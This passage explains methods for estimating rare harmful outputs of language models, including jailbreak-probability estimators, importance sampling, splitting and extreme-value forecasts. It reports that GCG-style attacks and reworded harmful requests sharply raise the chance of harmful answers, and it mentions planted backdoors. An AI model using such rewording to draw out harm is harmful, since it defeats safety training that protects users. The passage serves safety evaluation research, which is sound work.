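The error depended heavily on the choice of ruler. The ruler that had done best on the digits had an average error of about 4,000% on jailbreaks. Another, based on logistic regression, was the best at separating jailbreaks from other answers by a common statistical measure, but its average error was 115%. Increasing the sample from 20,000 to 500,000 did not remove a poor ruler's error.

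The reason is the same excess of false alarms as before. Let η be the share of hostile users, and let L be the chance that a benign query exceeds the threshold, divided by the chance that a hostile one does. The relative error from benign queries is

((1 − η)/η) · L.

Suppose 25% of hostile queries exceed the threshold and only 1 in 4,000 benign ones do, so that L is 1/1,000. The estimate is then twice the true value if one user in 1,000 is hostile, and about 1,000 times the true value if one in a million is. A ruler therefore has to keep almost all benign queries below the threshold. Ordinary measures of classification accuracy barely test this.

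When no reference values are available, the researchers recommend using a statistic that gives special weight to this kind of leakage to choose a ruler. The statistic ranked the best ruler first, but this is weak evidence because the comparison covered only six types of ruler.

The researchers also tested whether the correction works for another style of attack. They applied the same ruler and threshold to prompts in the style of GCG, an attack that adds strings of optimised tokens to a request. With one hostile user in 1,000, the target value was 7.6 in 100,000. When they used the precision and recall from the original attacks, they got an estimate of 4.4 in 100,000, which is 42% too low. The error fell to 2.9% after they recalculated both from labelled GCG examples.

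An error of 42% is tolerable if only the order of magnitude matters. But the researchers could measure and correct it only because they already had labelled examples of the new attack. A tester who has never seen the next style of attack can't do either, and the error could be larger than 42%.

### A guarantee against estimates that are too high

*SCARCE* also provides a mathematical guarantee. At each level, it considers the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one. The ratio starts at 1, and under the method's assumptions its expected value never rises from one level to the next. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits how often the ratio can become large. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that

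estimate < true probability/δ

at every level, even if the tester stops early. With δ = 0.05, the estimate is less than 20 times the true probability with 95% confidence.

This guarantee protects against overestimation, but a developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs protection against underestimation. Suppose the estimate is one in a million. The guarantee implies, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is more than one in 20 million. It sets no upper limit, so the true probability could be one in 1,000. A method that always returned zero would satisfy the guarantee. The paper's appendix describes the reported probability as a valid upper bound, but the inequality only gives a lower bound on the true probability.

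The proof assumes that the estimate at each level is correct or too low on average. It also treats the precision and recall correction as given, so it wouldn't have revealed the 42% error on the new attacks.

A guarantee against underestimation would have to show that the samples had not missed an important failure region. Subset simulation can miss one without warning, as in Breitung's example, and an estimate that is far too low as a result still meets the guarantee against overestimation.

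## How accurate are estimates over inputs when the true probability is known?

*SCARCE* had only rough reference values for its jailbreak estimates. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by choosing a failure whose occurrences a computer can count. Their models are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but with only one, two or four layers. The failure occurs when the model's most likely next token is one particular target token.

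The models were small enough for Wu and Hilton to run 2³² prompts, or about 4.3 billion, from each of eight input distributions and count how often each token was the top output. The distributions included strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code ending in a colon, and unconnected English words. From each distribution they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to the computation of about 65,536 runs. For a probability of one in a million, crude Monte Carlo with that many runs finds no failures 94% of the time.

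Most later work has changed one part of this test. Dorman and colleagues study whole completions instead of single tokens, and Eshra and colleagues apply subset simulation to models they can only query. Parulekar and Liu keep the models, prompts and target tokens, but change the estimator and how they score it.

### Searching through the prompts

Wu and Hilton tested two forms of importance sampling, both of which use the target token's logit. A logit is a number that the model computes for each token in its vocabulary, and the model outputs the token with the highest one.

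Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) gives each position in the prompt its own proposal distribution:

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T).

pᵢ(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, and T sets how far the proposal moves from the original distribution. The score sᵢ(v) approximates how much the target's logit would rise if v were at position i. It is computed from the gradient, averaged over prompts drawn from the proposal. With T = 1, if one token's score is 3 points higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 20 times what it was in the original distribution.

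ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. Suppose the last two tokens each have 1,000 equally likely values, and the target's logit is 7 if they match and 0 otherwise. No single token is better than any other, so ITGIS has no reason to change the original distribution. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T),

where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit on prompt x. With T = 1, each matching prompt gets a weight of e⁷, or about 1,100, so the share of matching prompts rises from 1 in 1,000 to about half.

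MHIS can't sample from this distribution directly, so it uses a Markov chain. Each move picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the new prompt. The GCG jailbreak attack uses gradients in a similar way. Both importance sampling methods weight real runs of the model, so they give an estimate of zero if none of their prompts produces the target.

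### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary prompts and calculate how much of it lies in the failure region, so they don't need to find a failing prompt.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simplest method. For each sampled prompt, it records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit, then treats this difference as normally distributed. If the average shortfall is 12 points and the standard deviation is 2, the target has the highest logit only when the shortfall is six standard deviations below average, which has a probability of about one in a billion. The estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the fit. If the standard deviation were 2.2, the estimate would be 25 times higher.

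Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the activation just before the model computes its logits, which is a vector of 512 numbers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record this activation for n random prompts and whiten it, meaning rescale and rotate it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target token.
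3. Split every recorded activation into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of combinations that produce the target.

If the activations were normally distributed, the vector in step 2 would be the most probable failing activation. Engineers centre their samples on this kind of point when they shift a candidate pool towards failure.

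The gain comes from step 4. With n = 65,536 there are 4.3 billion combinations, as many as in the brute-force count, and sorting lets QLD count them without checking each one. But the step assumes that a and b are independent, and whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the target wins when a and b are both unusually large, and each is large on 1 prompt in 1,000. QLD estimates 1 in a million, but the true probability is zero if large values of a and b never occur together and 1 in 1,000 if they always do.

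### The first ranking

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. (A post by ARC prints the ratio inverted, which would give overestimates the larger loss.) The loss is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe.

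An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each estimate p̂ to a·p̂ᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss on target tokens whose true probabilities they knew. After this adjustment, both forms of importance sampling did better than QLD, which did better than GLD. GLD was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen probability. ITGIS did best on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

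The advantage of MHIS did not extend to GPT-2, a larger model from 2019. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues added a quick gradient test that discards poor replacement tokens before the model runs on them. This cut the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model, with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, the original and faster versions both gave estimates far from the true probabilities. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too low because the chain rarely reaches the rare event within 65,536 model calls.

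### Why ARC prefers the method that lost

ARC still favours activation methods, mainly because some failures are too hard to find by searching for inputs. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits that looks random. Finding an input with one particular hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. Treating the bits as fair coin flips gives the right probability, about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

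ARC also wants to use the estimates in training, where a developer could adjust a model's weights to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which the developer finds prompts that cause the failure and trains on them. An activation method could provide a training signal even for a failure that nobody can trigger.

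This is an argument about what better methods might do, and QLD's results don't yet support it. Training against a flawed estimate could also fail by changing the model in ways that lower the estimate but not the true probability.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu combine the two approaches in GA-AMLS, which applies adaptive multilevel splitting to activations instead of prompts. The performance function is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit once this margin reaches zero. The margin changes smoothly, so the method can follow its slope.

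The method first fits a distribution π to 65,536 recorded activations. At each level it keeps the best 40% of 2,000 samples, copies them to restore the original number, and moves each copy 900 times. A move from activation u proposes

u′ = u + h · ∇log π(u) + √(2h) · ξ,

where h is the step size and ξ is random noise. The middle term pulls the sample back towards typical activations. The method then accepts or rejects the move as in subset simulation, with π as the input distribution. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

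Each move requires running only the last step of the model, but such an estimate takes about 40 million moves. GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the two importance samplers. On the two-layer model, it uses over 100 times as many arithmetic operations as ITGIS's forward passes. The same amount of computation would be enough for more than seven million crude Monte Carlo runs, which could measure a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within about 12% but would be far too few for one in a billion.

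### The ranking depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu object to Wu and Hilton's correction because a tester who needs an estimate doesn't know the true probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

loss = p^(α−2) · ∫ₚ^p̂ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small number ε prevents the infinite penalty, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With ε = 0 and α = 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. Leaving out ε, the penalties for a tenfold error are:

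| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 283.5 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for neutral comparisons and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. On Wu and Hilton's test, the average losses were:

| Layers | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
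| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When both kinds of error count equally, GA-AMLS performs best on two models and nearly ties with QLD on the third. When underestimates count more, QLD performs best on all three because it tends to overestimate, which avoids the heaviest penalties. These overestimates are large. On the Python prompts with the one-layer model, QLD's loss at α = 2 was 5.3, the same as if every estimate were about 550 times too high.

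Both importance samplers now rank below QLD, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's result. They often give estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and the correction no longer masks these zeros. Parulekar and Liu also improved QLD's results by fixing a bug in its published code, so the correction may not explain the whole reversal.

A constant guess can have a lower loss than these methods. All the true probabilities lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, so always guessing "1 in 10 million" is never wrong by more than a factor of 100. At α = 1.5, the loss from this guess is at most 16.2 for any token, which is less than the average loss of every method in the table. At α = 2, always guessing "1 in 100,000" gives a loss of at most 8.2, far less than QLD's average on the two- and four-layer models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a real tester doesn't know the range in advance and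 a constant guess can't show which of two failures is rarer. A few very bad estimates also raise the averages. Still, uncorrected estimates from these methods are not reliable even to within a factor of 100.

The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, even with 4.3 billion runs. A token with a probability of one in a billion comes up only about four times, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated the comparison without the tokens whose reference values were least certain. GA-AMLS then lost its consistent lead at α = 1.5, especially on the two-layer model. Its advantage is largest for the rarest events. For tokens with probabilities above about 1 in 2 million on the two-layer model, QLD's loss was 15 and GA-AMLS's was 89.

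### When the fitted tail is wrong

GA-AMLS measures a probability under the fitted distribution π, which can differ greatly from the probability over real prompts. The difference depends most on the choice of tail for π. Under a normal distribution, a coordinate exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. Under the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom that Parulekar and Liu chose, it does so about once in 1,100. The recorded activations can be used to check which tail fits a single coordinate, but they contain few or no examples of the rare combinations of 512 coordinates that produce a target token.

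Parulekar and Liu tested the effect on 12 target tokens for hexadecimal prompts, the hardest of the eight distributions. They counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Fitted distribution | Share at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

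The choice made little difference on Python and English prompts. A version of the Student-t distribution in which extreme coordinates tend to occur together also removed the remaining 8%, but this result is for a single token.

Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal this kind of error. Over five runs per token, GA-AMLS's estimates typically varied by no more than about 25%, while its errors varied between tokens by a factor of 5 in the best setting and over 1,000 in the worst. (Some settings included tokens that Parulekar and Liu had picked for their large errors.) The Markov chains also appeared to work properly, so a tester could get consistent results, see no sign of trouble in the chains, and still be off by several orders of magnitude.

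Another weakness of the samples, and of QLD, is that an activation that produces the target may not correspond to any prompt. The estimated failure probability then includes the probability that the fitted distribution assigns to that activation, even though no user could cause the failure.

### Calculating the probability without sampling

Researchers at ARC have also tried to avoid sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate, layer by layer, how a network transforms a whole distribution of inputs. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed function to each.

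This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its ReLU has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The sums in the next layer are weighted combinations of such values, so their means and variances can be calculated from those of the previous layer, and the same steps can be repeated up to the output.

The values stop being normally distributed after the first ReLU, so Wu and colleagues track higher cumulants as well as means and covariances. Higher cumulants describe how a distribution departs from the normal shape, and are all zero for a normal distribution. In a wide layer each sum has many terms, which keeps it close to normal, so a few cumulants are enough. Wu and colleagues show that if they track cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. Their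 proof covers polynomial functions in place of ReLU, and the ReLU experiments agree with it.

To test rare events, the last ReLU was replaced with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities near 1 in 570,000, where 5,695 samples would contain 0.01 failures on average. Crude Monte Carlo would need about six million samples to match that error. The method remained better than all the alternatives tested until probabilities approached 1 in 57 million.

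This is much more accurate than any of the transformer results, but the networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs. Training gives weights a structure that the calculation doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues expect that handling it will require information about how training proceeded. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. A planted backdoor would be even harder to handle, and Wu and colleagues list adversarially chosen networks as an open problem.

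They also used the estimates for training, as ARC hopes to do. A network of width 8 learned to imitate one of width 16 without seeing any sampled inputs, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The experiment did not involve a rare failure, so it is still unknown whether such training would make such failures less likely.

### From one token to a harmful answer

A harmful answer consists of hundreds of tokens, and each depends on those before it. QLD and GA-AMLS require a failure event that can be determined from a single activation vector, such as "the next token is 'tree'". The event "the answer contains working instructions for a weapon" does not qualify, because the model may reach the harmful part in many ways and a grader has to read the result. A tester could record the activation at the start of the answer and train a predictor of harm on it, but the predictor's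 errors would add to those in the fitted tail. ARC acknowledges that single-token failures are unrealistic, since a developer worried about one token could block it with a filter.

The prompts are just as artificial, because their tokens are independent. ITGIS requires this independence, and MHIS relies on it to make proposals with little compute. QLD and GLD need only a sample of prompts, not the probability of each one, so they could be applied to real conversations without changes. This is a practical advantage over importance sampling, but nobody in this line of work has tested how accurate QLD and GLD would be on real conversations.

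With a large model, the tester also lacks the known probabilities that were used to correct and compare the estimates. Parulekar and Liu offer a partial substitute, which is to choose the fitted distribution using tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which crude Monte Carlo can measure with little compute, and then apply it to rarer tokens. A developer could do the same with relatively common failures of a large model. But the distribution chosen this way still produced the severe underestimate on hexadecimal prompts, and the most dangerous failures may have little in common with the frequent ones.

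Researchers who want to measure harmful text have therefore mostly stopped using random prompts. Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed, which lets them work with complete answers from models with several billion parameters.

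## How can the chance of harm from a single prompt be estimated?

A tester who fixes the prompt and treats only the answer as random estimates the elicitation probability, and doesn't have to decide which prompts to include or how to weight them. The tester also knows the original distribution of answers exactly, because a language model computes the probability of each token before sampling it. Researchers presented two methods for estimating the elicitation probability at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and published two more that September and October.

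The elicitation probability doesn't depend on how often the prompt is sent or how the model responds to other prompts, so a hidden trigger in another prompt doesn't affect it. Angell et al. and Dorman et al. sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, so their estimates don't apply to a product that runs at a lower temperature.

### The weight of an answer

To use importance sampling, the tester needs the weight of each answer. Let pᵢ be the probability that the target model gives to the i-th token of an answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and let qᵢ be the probability under the proposal. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the weight of an answer with L tokens is

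w = (p₁/q₁) · (p₂/q₂) · … · (p_L/q_L).

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the number of answers drawn. Suppose a harmful answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.4 under the target and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 under the proposal. Its weight is 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.025, so it counts as one fortieth of a failure.

Real answers have hundreds of tokens, and small differences between the models add up. The logarithm of the weight is the sum of the logarithms of the token ratios. If these are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, meaning that a typical ratio is within about 10% of its usual value, the standard deviation for L tokens is σ = 0.1√L. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

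(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals the number of draws if all weights are the same and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates. When log-weights are normally distributed, the effective sample size is a share e^(−σ²) of the draws:

| Tokens | Standard deviation of the log-weight | Effective share of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 82% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.005% |

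When answers are 400 tokens long, a sample of 10,000 has an effective size of about 180. The best possible proposal avoids this problem because its token ratios multiply to the same number for every harmful answer. A practical proposal has to keep that product nearly constant across harmful answers while producing many of them.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues build the proposal distribution by altering the target model's internal activations while it generates an answer, so that it refuses less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also makes the importance weights more uneven. Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the target.

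One option is to let the altered model write only the beginning of the answer and the original model write the rest. Every token ratio after the switch is exactly 1, so only the tokens before it affect the weight. With a switch after 20 tokens, the calculation above gives an effective share of 82%, however long the answer is. This suits refusals, since the first few words often determine whether the model refuses or complies.

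The other adjustment is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token, so that the proposal can produce any answer the target can. This limits the weights less tightly than in Kim and colleagues' maths tests, where a 10% share of the original distribution kept every weight below 10. Here a 10% share limits the ratio to 10 for each token, so the limit on the weight of a 20-token answer is 10²⁰.

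The cross-entropy method sets the strength of the alteration, the switching point and the mix, using a tenth of the requests. The same proposal is used for all 313 requests from StrongREJECT. With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with crude Monte Carlo estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues put the overall saving at a factor of 10 to 20 and report that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Crude Monte Carlo with 500 answers would find a failure of that probability only 5% of the time.

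The reference values are unreliable for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison left out requests whose reference value was zero, so the smallest reference values are each based on a single harmful answer. Even ten failures in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The evidence is therefore good for probabilities above 1 in 1,000 but weak below 1 in 10,000, although the method also returned estimates as low as 5 in a trillion.

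The method also worked on ordinary questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts, in tests on two models with 20 questions for each behaviour. It saved more on flattery, which was rarer. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only single answers from models without a separate reasoning stage. A long chain of reasoning would add many more token ratios unless the original model generated most of it.

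### Training the proposal in stages

To build and tune their proposal, Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour, which may not exist for a very rare failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a copy of the target model and gradually changes its weights. In each of 300 rounds, the method generates 128 outputs and adjusts the copy to raise a search score, which tends to be higher when the failure is more likely. A penalty on departures from the target's token probabilities grows when the effective sample size falls below a set level and shrinks when it rises above that level. After training, the tester freezes the copy and draws new outputs for the estimate.

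The reason for balancing these two aims can be seen in the formula for the error. If a share r of the proposal's outputs are failures, then with n outputs

(relative standard error)² = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how unevenly the weights are spread among the failures. With n = 128, r = 0.3 and perfectly even weights, the relative standard error is 14%. Training aims for an effective sample size of 10% among the failures, which corresponds to χ² = 9 and raises the error to 50%.

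Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most tests, the failure was a particular token appearing anywhere in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. They chose such events because the reference values for their probabilities can be very accurate. For each output, they added up the probability that the model gave the token at each step, stopping if the token appeared. For the rarest event on Gemma-2, with a probability of 1.1 in a billion, this gave a relative standard error of 1.3% from about a million ordinary outputs. Counting appearances in the same number of outputs would have found 0.001 on average.

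The main measure was the number of outputs needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. For crude Monte Carlo this is about 3/p, because it mainly has to avoid finding no failures. The results for GPT-2 Small were:

| Event | Probability | Outputs, crude Monte Carlo | Outputs, trained proposal | Saving including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, output of 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750× |
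| One token, output of 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949× |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| Three common tokens in any order | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 0.007× |

In the last row, the trained proposal took nearly 150 times as much computing time as crude Monte Carlo. Training for a single token and an output of 10 tokens took 213 seconds on one graphics processor, long enough for crude Monte Carlo to generate about 46,000 outputs. The method is therefore worth using only for failures rarer than roughly 1 in 15,000. On Gemma-2, the proposal needed 1,445 outputs for events that took crude Monte Carlo 135 million, a large saving, though smaller than on GPT-2 Small.

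These are the best-checked estimates of very small probabilities for sampled text, but the events are much easier to search for than harm. The search score was the average log-probability of the token that defined the event, and harmful advice has no such direct measure. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary step instead, such as issuing a delete command when the failure is an agent destroying data. In a small test, they trained a proposal on one token and used it for events that also required other tokens. The error grew as the events differed more from what the score measured.

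### Editing whole completions

Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain of complete texts, all written by the target model, instead of building a proposal model. Each move cuts the current text at a random position, has the model write a new ending, and compares the scores of the two versions. The chain always accepts a new version that scores higher, and accepts one that scores lower by d with probability e^(−b·d), where b sets how strongly the chain favours high scores. With b = 0.5, it accepts a drop of two points 37% of the time.

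The chain visits each text in proportion to its original probability multiplied by e^(b·score). Dividing by this factor recovers the original distribution, except for an unknown constant for each value of b. The method runs chains at many values of b, from small to large, and estimates all the constants together from the scores that neighbouring chains have in common. The calculation involves no product of token ratios, because the same model writes every ending.

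The model was TinyStories-8M, trained on simple children's stories, and each completion had 100 tokens. The two scores were the text's log-probability and its automated readability index, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the reading age a text requires. Both crude Monte Carlo and the chains generated more than 400 million tokens per score. The chains gave estimates for events orders of magnitude rarer than any crude Monte Carlo could find.

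Dorman and colleagues had no independent reference values for the rarest probabilities. When they doubled the length of the chains, some of the rarest estimates changed by nearly their full size, so the team considers the order of magnitude likely to be right. Chains weighted very strongly towards high scores tended to get stuck on one extreme text, because almost any edit would lower its score.

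Some of the texts rated hardest to read were hard only according to the formula. In one, a character's name turned into "Trururu" followed by dozens more repetitions of "ru", which the formula counts as one very long word. The model gave such texts a surprisingly high probability. A developer could block them with a simple limit on repetition, but the example shows that a search will exploit any weakness in the formula.

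A yes-or-no grader cannot guide the chain towards failures, so Dorman and colleagues recommend a gradual substitute, such as counting words that suggest unsafe content. Yang and colleagues tried the chains on five of their single-token events, using their own search score. The chains gave good estimates for the events with probabilities of 6 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. For the three rarer events, from 1.8 in a million down to 1.4 in 100 million, the chains never produced the token, so their estimates were zero. The trained proposal was within a factor of about 1.5 on all five events and used somewhat less computing time. The comparison is biased towards the trained proposal, because its developers ran both methods and did not tune the chains to each event. It still shows that chains can pass the standard convergence check without finding a single failure.

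### Copying promising beginnings

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also leave the model unchanged. Their method is a form of splitting that works on unfinished answers, and it needs no training:

1. Start a fixed number of answers with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Let the target model extend each answer by a few tokens.
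3. Sort the unfinished answers into groups that seem about equally likely to end in failure.
4. Copy answers in small groups and drop answers from large ones until all groups have about the same size. Share each group's total weight equally among its members.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose that 2 of 100 unfinished answers look promising. After step 4 there are 50 promising answers with a weight of 0.0004 each and 50 ordinary ones with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the promising answers and none of the others end in failure, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Crude Monte Carlo with 100 answers would usually have found no failures. The weights don't depend on token ratios, so they don't deteriorate in the same way as answers get longer. But all 50 promising answers continue one of only two beginnings, so they provide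 less information than 50 independent answers would.

The estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it very noisy. Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, using 14,336 answers per run to estimate a probability whose reference value was 1.24 in 100,000. Random grouping needed more than five times as many answers as crude Monte Carlo for the same accuracy. Grouping by the toxicity score needed more than twice as many as crude Monte Carlo, probably because a few words of a story reveal little about whether it will become toxic. Grouping by the model's hidden states early on and by the toxicity score later worked best, needing about half as many answers as crude Monte Carlo.

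Saving half is modest, and the reported accuracy looks better than it is. The best versions had errors of 1% to 4%, but these are differences between the average of 40 runs and a reference value. That reference value is based on about 13 failures and is uncertain by 28%. For the version with the largest saving, the error in a single run was typically larger than the probability being estimated.

The same paper tested Angell and colleagues' method on the toxic stories. The spread of the method's estimates implies that it needed about 1.6 times as many answers as crude Monte Carlo, whereas Angell and colleagues found that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer. The two tests differed in the model, the failure event and the people running the method, so a tester shouldn't expect either figure to hold in a new case.

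For three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the reference probabilities of failure were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Averaged over five runs of 1,024 answers each, Weighted Ensemble had relative errors of 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. Crude Monte Carlo with the same total of 5,120 answers would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. The failures in this test were too common for either method to be useful.

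### Why these scores are not surrogates

Yang and colleagues call their search score a surrogate, but it does a different job from an engineer's Gaussian process. AK-MCS counts the failures that its surrogate predicts, so every false safe lowers the estimate. In the methods for single prompts, a score or an alteration to the model only decides where to sample:

| Method | What guides the sampling | What turns the sample into a probability |
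|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Altered activations | Exact token ratios |
| Yang and colleagues | A search score used in training | Exact token ratios |
| Dorman and colleagues | A score for complete texts | The acceptance rule and estimated constants |
| Liu and colleagues | Hidden states and the grader's score | The rule for sharing weights |

The nearest engineering equivalent, the correction by Dubourg and colleagues, has the same weakness. Suppose a harmful answer can arise in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million, and the search score detects only one of them. After training, the proposal produces the detected kind in 30% of its answers and the other kind still once in a million. A sample of 1,000 answers then contains about 300 failures with similar weights, and the estimate is one in a million, half the true value. Almost every repeat gives the same result.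 About one run in 1,000 includes the other kind, with a weight near 1, and gives an estimate about 500 times too high.

The effective sample size can't be used to detect an unrecognised kind of harmful answer, because it is calculated only from the answers in the sample. If that kind made up 99% of the chance of harm, the usual estimate would be 100 times too low and would look just as reliable.

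Liu and colleagues showed a milder version of this by changing the definition of failure after sampling. They set up each method for stories above a high toxicity threshold, then reused the samples to estimate the probability of exceeding a lower one. The reference probability for the lower threshold was 2.9 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.2 in 10,000, because its proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories, while Weighted Ensemble gave estimates between 2.85 and 3.3 in 10,000. A developer who expects the definition of harm to change therefore has a reason to prefer Weighted Ensemble, even where it saves little computation.

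### The estimate belongs to one wording

An elicitation probability that is accurate for one wording of a request may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the most dangerous rewrite.

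Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, so the researchers checked 100 of the requests by ordinary sampling, with 100 answers per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A tester who wants to know how a model handles a request therefore needs estimates for many wordings. These estimates can also be used to make forecasts about untested prompts.

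## Can rare failures be forecast by extrapolation?

A developer who has measured elicitation probabilities for 1,000 prompts may want to know the highest probability to expect among a million user prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, uses extreme value theory to forecast this. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a 100-year flood from a few decades of records. The method fits a trend to the highest probabilities in the test set and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

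### A line through the ten worst prompts

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

and fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

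Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and exp(−exp(−Q)) turns it back into a probability. (The paper prints the sign of b the wrong way round in this last step.)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and the other high scores lie on the line through these points. Then a is −5.68 and b is −19.52. For 100,000 prompts, Q is −1.41, so the forecast for the worst prompt is 1.7%. If the forecast is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by 2/3, from −6 at 100 prompts to −4 at 1,000, −2.67 at 10,000 and −1.78 at 100,000. The same line predicts that about one prompt in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%.

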